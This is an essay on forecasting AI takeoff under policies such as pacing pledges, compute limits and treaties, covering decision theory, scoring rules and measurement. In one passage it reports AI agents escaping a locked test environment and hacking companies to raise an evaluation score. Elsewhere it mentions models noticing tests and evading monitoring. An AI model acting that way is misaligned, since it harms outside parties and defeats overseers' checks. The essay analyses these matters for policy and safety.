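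The commentator Mowshowitz made a more direct challenge in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Describing how outsiders had reacted, he wrote, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" A broken pledge makes other companies' pledges less believable, so they are less likely to reach an agreement. If the February decision lowered the chance of a slowdown by four percentage points, it lost about as much expected time as a lone halt would have gained.

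Anthropic has since acted more cautiously than its February reasoning might suggest. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In November the company paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay in training. The training delay matters more for takeoff, because a lab that holds back a finished model can still use it for research.

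A company can refuse to promise a pause, pause anyway when the downsides are acceptable, and lobby for a law that binds everyone, without contradicting itself. Amodei's company takes its rivals' racing as given when it makes promises, but treats it as changeable when it lobbies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and describes the size of the risk as "something we could change with our actions". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laws Amodei proposes include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

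### How correct forecasts add up to a race

OpenAI and Google DeepMind can reason just as Anthropic did. Each company finds that stopping alone would lengthen takeoff by about two months, and correctly concludes that the race will go on without it.

In Gan's model, three companies can each add two months alone, but a common rule for all three adds 51 months, which is 45 more than their separate efforts combined. No company's forecast includes those 45 months, because no company can produce them by itself. Although no company can stop the race alone, it doesn't follow that the race can't be stopped.

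The companies' plans are also self-consistent. Each company expects the others to race, so it races too, and then sees that the others did. Each company's reasoning is sound, so none of them will find an error in it through experience. The error arises only when someone who could bind all the companies, such as a legislator, adopts a company's forecast and treats the race as a fact they can't change.

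Companies can try to escape the race by promising to delay development under certain conditions, and Anthropic's policy contains two such promises. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, once it has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. The leading labs are usually only months apart, so the first promise will rarely apply. If every lab made the second promise and none yet had strong safety measures, all of them could keep racing without breaking it.

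Treaties often avoid this problem by taking effect once a minimum number of countries have ratified them. Labs could do the same with a pledge that binds its signers as soon as all the leading labs have signed.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something simpler in November 2026. Each lab would adopt "common limits" on capability and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in the proposed one. Even with a perfect measure, a lab that reached a limit would have to decide whether to stay there while a rival went past it.

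### The Pacing the Frontier letter

AI company employees had already tried to change the conditions under which their employers were racing. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28, 2026, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the tools were for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary, so someone could sign the letter without wanting a slowdown yet. Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Pachocki.

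A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on an evaluation. Sam Altman said the incident made OpenAI pause its training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the letter's aim as a company. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

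One signature has almost no effect on its own. If the letter raised the chance of a slowdown by two percentage points and every signer deserved equal credit, each would have added about 35 minutes to the expected length of takeoff, which is still well worth the effort of signing. The two points are a guess, and the letter may have had no effect at all, but the arithmetic shows why a researcher can sensibly choose projects that assume a race and also sign a letter against it.

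The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank behind the 23 policy recommendations by Fist, Khan and colleagues, cautiously supported the letter. IFP found three claims in it: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to pace is a good response. It considered the first uncertain but supported by evidence. The other two rest more on argument than on measurement, though IFP thought the risks serious enough to justify preparing now. It warned that a government without a careful plan might respond to a crisis with a crude measure such as a ban on data centers.

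IFP also thought "pacing" was too vague and suggested an if-then version. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research into safety work or spreading existing AI.

This approach suits people who disagree about takeoff speed. Someone who expects slow progress can accept a threshold they think no company will reach, while someone who expects an explosion gets a rule that applies when the explosion begins. They might still fail to agree on where to put the threshold, and Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests suggests that companies will dispute whether they have crossed it. An incentive might also be too weak during a race, when every company has a strong reason to keep its compute on research.

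### Plans A to D

The AI Futures Project sorts possible futures, which it calls Plans A to D, by how much political will there is to control AI development. Marsh describes what each involves.

| Plan | Who makes the main decisions | What they do | What happens to the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The American and Chinese governments | Agree to slow takeoff and verify compliance | It ends by agreement |
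| B | The American government | Builds a lead of a year or more and uses it for alignment research | It continues between countries |
| C | Companies, with a leader somewhat concerned about alignment | Gather compute and power in order to buy time for alignment later | It continues, and the leader hopes to slow down near the end |
| D | Companies, with a leader unconcerned about alignment | Race to superintelligence while a few employees work on the risks | It continues to the end |

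Marsh considers Plan A by far the safest and also the least likely. He thinks the world is heading toward C or D. The same technology could lead to any of the four plans, so how long takeoff lasts depends partly on how much governments care.

Rodriguez and Cox report that the AI Futures Project gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens, and he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on humanity under current conditions. If the risk without Plan A is 60%, an illustrative figure chosen to fit that view, then raising the chance of Plan A from 5% to 20% would lower the overall risk from about 58% to 51%. Most of the risk would remain because Plan A would still probably not happen.

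Critics can call such plans selectively optimistic. Plan A is based on pessimism about alignment and about companies, yet it relies on two rival governments to recognize the danger in time, open their laboratories to each other and keep a deal going for a decade. A critic can object that the plan assumes the cooperation that is hardest to get, and that governments sensible enough to provide it might have avoided disaster some other way.

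This objection also applies to the 15% risk estimate. A world in which Plan A happens probably has unusually careful leaders, who account for part of its safety. Campaigners who pushed two reluctant governments into the same treaty should expect a higher risk, because those governments would enforce it less well. The 15% is the risk to expect on *learning* that Plan A has happened, and it may be too low for a Plan A brought about by political pressure.

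Supporters can fairly reply that they publish the plan as a recommendation, with low odds attached, so they aren't assuming that cooperation will come. A plan with a 10% chance can still be the best one to work for if the alternatives are bad enough and the work changes its odds. The objection would be decisive only against someone who took the 2040 date as a forecast and became complacent.

Strategists can also be too pessimistic about politics. American politicians of both parties fear what powerful AI companies could do to them at home, and Chinese leaders care a great deal about stability. Both governments might become cautious for domestic reasons, even if they trust each other little. Calling the race inevitable makes this possibility harder to notice and makes anyone who proposes restraint sound naive.

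### Can a decision-maker predict its own decision?

When a president is deciding whether to sign a treaty, her advisers can treat the 15% as a forecast, but her own decision will determine the outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether she can assign a probability to her choice while she is still making it.

Isaac Levi argued in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that a president can't assign a probability to her own choice while she is deliberating about it. One of his reasons concerns betting. Someone who gives an event a 15% chance should think $15 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. But if the event is the president's own signature, she can make sure the ticket pays, so the price she accepts doesn't show how likely she thinks the event is. Levi also argued that a rational person who knows which option is best, and is sure of choosing it, would have to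 give every other option a probability of zero. The others would then no longer be real options, so there would be nothing to deliberate about.

Alan Hájek disagreed in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He replied that a bet that changes a person's choice is a poor way to measure the probability of that choice, but the probability may still exist. People often have good evidence about what they will choose, such as what they chose last time, and they still have it while they deliberate.

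Hájek seems right that people can make such predictions, but on either view the president shouldn't use hers as a reason. She should compare what would happen if she signed with what would happen if she didn't, and her own 15% isn't part of that comparison. If she reasons, "I probably won't sign, so there will be a race, so I should prepare to win it," she is using a prediction of her decision as a reason for making it. Her staff still need the 15%, since they have to prepare for both outcomes before she decides.

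The president's later choices are harder to handle. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a famous case in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book. The best outcome is that he agrees and writes the review, and the worst is that he agrees and never writes it. If he agrees, he will in fact keep putting it off. Jackson and Pargetter concluded that he ought to decline, although he also ought to agree and write the review. Their view is called actualism because they judge an option by what the person would actually do after taking it.

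Plan C puts a company in a similar position. The company plans to race now and pause later, when the danger is greatest. Suppose racing and then pausing is worth 10 points, holding back now is worth 6, and racing without ever pausing is worth 0. If the company thinks there is a chance q that it will pause, racing is worth 10q on average, so an actualist would race only if q is above 60%. A company that expects its investors to overrule a pause should hold back now.

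Opponents of actualism, such as Michael Zimmerman in *The Concept of Moral Obligation* (1996), hold that people ought to do their part in the best course open to them, even if they wouldn't follow through. They object that people could otherwise escape a duty by pointing to their own vices. For example, a company could say that it shouldn't promise to pause because it would break the promise. The objection would apply to a company that blamed its own weakness, but Anthropic's stated reason was about what rivals would do.

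But ignoring a likely failure can lead to catastrophe for everyone else. In *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), Douglas Portmore takes a position between the two views, arguing that what matters is which later actions a person can secure by what they intend now. Procrastinate should agree to write the review if forming a firm enough plan today would ensure that he writes it, and decline if nothing he does today would get it written.

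This is useful advice for companies and governments, which have more ways to bind themselves than a professor does. A company can give an outside board the power to stop training, and a legislature can write a limit that takes effect automatically at a given threshold. If they bind themselves this way, they can rely on the later pause as far as the arrangement would hold. If they could do so and choose not to, others have good reason to doubt that the pause will happen.

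### Preparing for both a race and a slowdown

Most planners will have to prepare for both possibilities, and the easiest measures to choose are those that help in either case. Marsh suggests that the US set up a registry of AI chips and develop equipment that lets a data center run approved models but not train new ones. He also wants a joint committee of Congress to investigate the possibility of an intelligence explosion. None of these measures slows American companies today, and a treaty would need the registry and the equipment. IFP looks for measures that are worthwhile even if fully automated research never arrives, and that don't put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. It suggests that philanthropists fund prizes for verification technology, which they could do before any talks begin.

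When a preparation is useful only under one condition, it can be worth spending a little now to keep it available. Suppose a funder has $10 million and there is a 15% chance of a slowdown. A quick safety program would produce 10 points of value whatever happens, while a slow one would produce 40 points in a slowdown and nothing in a race, or 6 on average. If the funder had to put everything into one program, the quick one would be better. The funder could also spend $9 million on the quick program and use the last million to recruit a small team and plan the slow one, raising the rest of the money only if governments sign a treaty. This gives up 1 point from the quick program, so it is worthwhile if being ready would add more than about 6.7 points in a slowdown.

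A hedge against a race can also make the race more likely. Measures that prepare a country to race, such as legal powers to combine its companies' compute or to sabotage foreign data centers, may make its own leaders less interested in a deal and its rival more afraid. For that reason, Marsh considers them much riskier than the chip registry. In the invented case, a small drop in the chance of a slowdown is enough to cancel the benefit. A measure that makes a racing takeoff one month longer raises the expected length only if the chance of a slowdown stays above 13.3%. If that chance drops from 15% to 13%, the expected takeoff is slightly shorter than it would have been without the measure.

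## How can forecasts that depend on policy be made and checked?

Anyone who prepares for both a race and a slowdown needs a forecast for each, and most published forecasts cover only the race. A forecaster can fill the gap in five steps:

1. Name the policy in full: who adopts it, what it requires, when it starts, and who enforces it and how.
2. Name the milestones, and say whose AI has to reach them.
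3. Forecast the time between them under every option the planner has, including no change.
4. Work out how rivals, investors and the companies themselves would respond to each option, and revise the forecasts.
5. Check whether the option that looked best in step 3 still looks best.

The last step applies the self-consistency test to every option, including the ones the planner doesn't favor.

Suppose the American government is considering the AI Futures Project's compute floors. Under these floors, leading American companies could use at most 5% of their compute on capabilities from AC onward. Outside auditors would check compliance, and violators would lose access to new chips. The forecaster could ask how many months would then pass between the first AC and the first TED-AI anywhere in the world. Gan's equation gives 18 months without the floors and about 28 with them, allowing for some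 help from safety research. But if Chinese developers carried on and reached TED-AI in month 22, the forecast with the floors would be 22 months, and China would get there first. The government might still prefer that to 18 months, or it might prefer floors that begin only when China agrees to match them.

Whoever writes the question also has to decide whether a treaty that collapses still counts. Medical researchers face a similar choice when some patients in a trial stop taking the drug. They usually compare everyone they assigned to the drug with everyone they didn't, because doctors can't make patients take what they prescribe. Likewise, a government can't guarantee that a treaty it signs will hold, so the most useful forecast for its decision is conditional on signing and includes the chance of collapse. A forecast conditional on the treaty holding for ten years will usually look better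 and could persuade a government to sign a fragile treaty.

### Observing an agreement and imposing one

A forecaster can follow these steps carefully and still answer the wrong question. The chance of a fast takeoff given that an agreement exists can be very different from the chance if somebody imposes one, because governments are more likely to sign an agreement when AI already looks dangerous.

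A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. In it, half of all possible worlds are fast-leaning, meaning their technology favors a fast takeoff. The chance of a fast takeoff in these worlds is 80% without an agreement and 40% with one. In the other half, the slow-leaning worlds, the chances are 20% and 10%. Frightened governments reach agreements in 40% of fast-leaning worlds but only 5% of slow-leaning ones. The table counts the outcomes in 2,000 worlds.

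| Kind of world | Agreements | Fast takeoffs after an agreement | No agreement | Fast takeoffs without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fast-leaning | 400 | 160 | 600 | 480 |
| 1,000 slow-leaning | 50 | 5 | 950 | 190 |
| All 2,000 | 450 | 165 (37%) | 1,550 | 670 (43%) |

Imposing an agreement in all 2,000 worlds would lead to 500 fast takeoffs, and preventing one in all of them would lead to 1,000, so an agreement cuts the chance of a fast takeoff from 50% to 25%. A government that saw only the bottom row would conclude that agreements lower the chance by about 7 percentage points, and might decide that diplomacy isn't worthwhile.

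Most of the effect disappears from the bottom row because 89% of the agreements are in fast-leaning worlds, while 61% of the worlds without one lean slow. With w for the kind of world, the two calculations are

P(fast | agreement) = Σ_w P(w | agreement) × P(fast | agreement, w)

P(fast | do(agreement)) = Σ_w P(w) × P(fast | agreement, w)

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an event that somebody brings about. The top formula uses P(w | agreement) because observing an agreement is evidence about which kind of world we are in, while the bottom formula uses P(w) because imposing an agreement provides no such evidence.

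The observed figures can even make a policy seem to have the opposite of its real effect. If governments reached agreements in 70% of fast-leaning worlds instead of 40%, fast takeoff would occur in 38% of cases with an agreement and 34% of cases without one. Agreements would seem to make fast takeoff more likely, even though they halved its chance in every world. The bias can also make a policy look better than it is, as it probably does in Kokotajlo's 15% risk estimate for Plan A. A forecaster who doesn't know which of these two biases is larger can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

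An investor who can't influence the treaty should use the observed odds, because news of an agreement is evidence about the technology. A government deciding whether to sign should use the imposed odds. It can estimate them by asking forecasters about each kind of world separately and then averaging, though this works only if someone has identified the differences that matter. Another way is to consider a close vote. If all 100 American senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes to pass. A forecaster could compare takeoff if the treaty gets 67 votes with takeoff if it gets 66, since worlds one vote apart are probably similar otherwise.

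### Only the chosen branch gets a score

If a treaty passes, nobody will find out how long takeoff would have lasted without it. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the rejected option without anyone noticing, and might even gain by deliberately giving a false forecast.

Suppose a government grades its forecaster by squared error, so that a forecast of 95% receives a penalty of 0.05² if the event happens and 0.95² if it doesn't. This is normally a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that the forecaster expects the smallest penalty from reporting honestly. The forecaster believes a fast takeoff is 95% likely if the government races and 50% likely if it signs an agreement. The government will choose whichever option has the lower forecast. If the forecaster reports both beliefs honestly, the government signs the agreement and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 95%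 for racing but falsely claims 99% for an agreement, the government races and the expected penalty is only 0.0475. The false forecast can't be checked against an outcome, because the government never signs the agreement.

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem mostly in work on decision markets, where people bet on what will happen if someone adopts a given policy. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) credits the term to the economist Robin Hanson. A trader might pay $37 for a contract that pays $100 if takeoff is fast after an agreement, and get the $37 back if there is no agreement. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that a decision market also needs a rule for turning prices into a decision. The obvious rule is to choose the action with the best forecast.

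Othman and Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that this rule gives forecasters bad incentives under any scoring method that treats success and failure symmetrically. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that this happens because the decision-maker can observe the results of only one decision.

Chen and her co-authors found a solution, which *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes as breaking the link between the forecasts and the final choice. The decision-maker chooses partly at random, giving every action some chance, and divides each penalty by the chance of the action that was chosen. If q is the chance of an action and L the expected penalty for the forecast about it, that action contributes

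q × (L / q) = L

to the forecaster's total. The q cancels out, so forecasters gain nothing by steering the decision. They don't need to know the exact chances, as long as they trust that every action has one.

Random choice would also solve the problem of observed and imposed agreements, because a coin toss is equally likely to produce an agreement in either kind of world. The contract's price would then be $25 instead of $37.

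But the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that looks worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, and the scores swing enormously if such choices are rare. If a government raced 1% of the time, it would have to multiply the penalties for forecasts about racing by 100. A forecaster who gave a fast takeoff a 95% chance and saw a slow one would get a penalty of about 90 instead of 0.9. No government should start a race to keep its forecasters honest anyway. A regulator could instead randomize smaller decisions, such as which research projects may use the newest model. This would show how much using older models slows research, which is one of the main unknowns in forecasting the effect of the nine-month rule, though it wouldn't measure the effect of a treaty.

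Forecasts are even harder to score when they change the outcome, as with a coin whose odds depend on the announced forecast. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found that ordinary proper scoring rules don't deter experts from manipulating events through their predictions, and constructed a simple class of rules that does deter them in a model with audits.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) reports more mixed results. For a yes-or-no question, if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, some scoring rules bring the forecaster's best-scoring report arbitrarily close to one that remains accurate after publication. No rule can do this in general when there are more than two possible outcomes. A government that publishes takeoff forecasts therefore has some reason to ask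 for the probability that takeoff will last less than two years, rather than a probability for every possible length.

Conditional questions remove part of this influence. If a published forecast changes takeoff only by changing which policy governments adopt, it doesn't affect how long takeoff would last under each policy. But the forecaster can still have a reason to influence which policy governments choose. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most research on scoring ignores this, and that a founding paper from 1956 explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event.

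Many of the people who know most about takeoff work for companies that a slowdown would affect. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* says the usual assumption, that experts don't care how others use their forecasts, is "patently false" in many real cases. A $10,000 accuracy prize is unlikely to change the forecast of an employee whose shares would lose $1 million under a compute limit. Governments should at least ask for forecasts from people without such a stake, even if those people know less.

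### How central banks forecast their own decisions

Central banks have dealt with a milder form of this problem for decades. They forecast inflation, which depends on the interest rates they set, so every forecast has to assume how the bank will act.

A central bank can base its forecast on the assumption that its interest rate stays where it is. This is easy to explain and shows whether the current rate is adequate, but it can describe a future that nobody expects. A forecast of AI takeoff that assumes a race has the same strengths and weaknesses. A bank can instead use the path of rates that financial markets expect, as the Bank of England has done for its main forecast since 2004. That comes closer to an unconditional forecast, because market prices average over what traders think the bank might do. The central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden publish forecasts based on the rates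 they plan to set. If a bank does this well, its plan and its forecast fit each other, much as they do in a self-consistent plan.

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* for November 2022 shows how much a forecast can depend on the policy it assumes. Markets expected the Bank to raise its rate from 3% to about 5.25%. On that path, the Bank forecast inflation of 1.4% in late 2024 and zero a year later, far below its 2% target. If the rate stayed at 3%, it forecast 2.2% and then 0.8%. The Bank meant readers to infer that it thought markets expected too many increases. But it did raise its rate to 5.25% by August 2023, and inflation in late 2024 was about 2.5%. Because rates roughly followed the path markets expected, we can check the first forecast, which was about a percentage point too low, but not the forecast for a constant 3%.

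In his 2024 review, *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England*, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, warned that a forecast built on market expectations of interest rates can mislead people when the Bank's policymakers don't share those expectations. He recommended giving the central forecast less prominence and publishing alternative scenarios, including ones that show how policy might respond to different events. He also wanted the Bank to drop its fan charts, which show a range of outcomes as widening bands of color. He left open whether the Bank should publish its own planned interest rates.

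His advice on scenarios applies well to AI. A few forecasts, each assuming a named policy, let readers see whether the uncertainty comes from the technology or from politics, which they can't see from an unconditional forecast with wide bands.

Publishing a planned policy path would be harder, because people have to believe it. In September 2011, Sweden's Riksbank planned to raise its interest rate over the next few years. Markets expected cuts, and the bank began cutting that December. A government that announced a ten-year limit on AI research would face much greater doubts, and companies that expected the limit to fail would stockpile chips. Central banks also make new forecasts several times a year and can learn from their mistakes, but takeoff will probably happen only once.

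### Workshops and scenarios about AI

In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause, tried to forecast the effects of AI policies. They described four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in takeoff speed, the number of leading developers, and how much laboratories and countries cooperated. Experts then named developments that might lead to each world. The organizers picked about twenty of the most important, matched them with government policies and joint action by companies, and wrote questions for a two-day workshop.

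About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered a typical question, and the organizers warned against treating the results as authoritative. The forecasts that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 were 51% and 68%, presumably with and without policies on AI hardware. Even if the forecasters were right, the policies might not explain the 17-point gap. A government that restricts hardware may already be worried about the number of developers, so the question needed to specify whether forecasters should suppose they had learned that a government adopted the policies, or that the policies were imposed regardless of circumstances.

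One of the stories from the workshop also shows how quickly the terms of a policy can go out of date. In it, terrorists use AI for mass blackmail, and the US then leads the world toward a treaty banning training runs above about 10^28 operations. According to the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (机器之心, 2026), Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26, so the treaty would have allowed runs a hundred times larger. A conditional forecast from 2023 could have predicted the effects of that limit correctly and still been useless to anyone hoping to slow down today's models.

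More recent conditional forecasts tend to come from mathematical models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and the AI Futures Project's estimates for compute floors both change one input and calculate the result. This makes their assumptions easier to check than a workshop's, but the calculations mostly leave out how rivals and politicians would respond.

The AI Futures Project tries to include those responses by writing out a policy as a detailed story, which it calls scenario scrutiny. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that many ambitious "plans fall apart if you look at them too closely". A writer who describes each year has to say who signs an agreement, what companies do during the talks, and what happens when someone cheats. Kokotajlo thinks people who expect to muddle through should also write down what that would look like.

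*AI 2040: Plan A* has already exposed one weakness in its own plan. Almost nothing important happens in the story until the US and China reach a deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret this, because he now favors regulating American companies first. The plan also lacks procedures for approving AI systems, a gap that might have gone unnoticed in a shorter proposal.

Scenario scrutiny is better at finding missing steps than at estimating probabilities. A story with 20 independent steps, each with a 90% chance, has only about a 12% chance of happening as written, but every added detail can make it feel more plausible. A planner could get more from the method by asking a skeptic to continue the story from the point where the treaty is weakest, and then forecasting takeoff from there. Officials who use the British government's scenarios would have to write one with a deliberate slowdown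 before they could test a treaty this way.

### Measurements that could test a forecast early

Nobody can score a forecast of how long takeoff will last until takeoff ends, but the forecast's parts are easier to check. A forecast of takeoff under a compute limit predicts that companies will move compute out of capability research, that research will slow by a certain amount, and that AI will then improve more slowly. If companies don't move the compute, the forecast's condition hasn't been met. If they do and research doesn't slow, the model behind the forecast is probably wrong.

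*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check how companies use their compute. Each company would log every job it runs, sort the jobs into capability research and other uses, and publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks. Outside auditors would verify the figures, and the company would describe about 30 projects picked at random from those it says don't improve capabilities. In the proposal's invented examples, capability research takes 66% of compute without pacing and 20% with it. Putting those shares into Gan's equation gives takeoffs of about 16.5 and 23.5 months.

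Dean and Larsen think the basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6%, even against companies trying to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error matters more under a stricter limit. In Gan's equation, hiding six points shortens takeoff by less than two months under a 20% limit but by almost six months under a 5% limit.

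Companies can also relabel capability research as other work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds AI up. They point out that a regulator could avoid loopholes entirely by counting everything an AI company does, but this would also restrict safety research and service to customers.

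Forecasters also need to check how strong the feedback loop is. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of r, the returns to research, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. Under the formula in *AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast, if one doubling of research speed took ten months, the next would take 8.9 months with the lowest estimate and 7.2 with the highest. After allowing for growth in compute, forecasters could therefore use two or three doublings as an early indication of which estimate is closer. Chan and colleagues want governments to require the data needed for such estimates, including how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and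 running automated researchers.

Some of these data already exist. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic may not be measuring quite the same thing, but at that pace a planner with a trigger at 50% can't wait for an annual report. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its figures on automation, oversight and compute to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. That prediction would be more useful if it included the size of the shift.

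Outside checks are still limited. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing the evidence for a takeoff forecast could make takeoff faster. Giving evaluators full access and publishing only their conclusions reduces that risk, but other forecasters then can't check the reasoning.

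### Should forecasters watch a model's loss or its abilities?

The most detailed recent dispute about measurement concerns pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that companies should use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Developers can measure loss before they know what the finished model can do, and loss keeps falling after models reach the top score on ordinary tests.

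Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, had a loss of 0.761. If the faster trend continues, OpenAI's released models will enter that range between April and late May 2027. At the older rate they would enter it in 2029 or 2030. A forecaster can therefore check within months whether the faster trend has held. An unreleased OpenAI model already had a loss of 0.732 in November, almost half the distance from Astra's loss to 0.70.

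Loss is harder to compare between companies. Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so its loss per token is lower for the same ability, as Davidmanheim warns. OpenAI also measures its loss on its own private code. Anthropic's best released model has a loss of 0.237, but that doesn't mean it is far ahead of a model with a loss of 0.761. For a fair comparison, companies would need to measure loss per character on a shared set of test documents.

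Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it would work badly as a limit. One reason is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Jiqizhixin compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
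| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss can also make progress seem to accelerate more than it has. According to Jiqizhixin, METR found that ability scores had accelerated far less than OpenAI's loss had.

Kaplan also worries about how companies would respond to a limit. A developer could make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it ends pretraining, without weakening the finished product. This would cost almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. The developer could also keep pretraining below the limit and use much more reinforcement learning, where mistakes in the rewards can teach a model to chase high scores. In Anthropic's tests, its larger recent models misbehaved less, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan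 admits this is preliminary, because the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested. He also accepts OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

His objections are persuasive against using loss as the only limit, but much weaker against using it to check forecasts. They are a case of Lucas's problem, because the link between loss and ability was observed in years when no company had a reason to make its loss look worse. Forecasters can keep using loss to check forecasts as long as nobody penalizes companies for lowering it. Once a limit takes effect, they would have to rely more on measures that are hard to fake, and Kaplan argues that a company can't easily lower its ability scores without lying or making its products worse. Anthropic's models currently score higher than OpenAI's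 on the index, so a limit on ability would probably bind Anthropic first. That makes it harder to dismiss his argument as self-interest.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring, along with measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

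Trends in AI capabilities offer another check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's 3.6-month doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. If a treaty halved the growth of compute and the compute-slowdown model is right, that length would grow about 1.8-fold over the next six months instead of 3.2-fold. The first results after a treaty might still follow the old trend, because companies would be releasing models they had trained before it.

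For the same reason, forecasters need results from models that companies haven't released. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the index, and its best public model scored 179.4. That gap is larger than the improvement from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access to such models. Kaplan also supports giving evaluators some days to test a new internal model before the company uses it for capability research.
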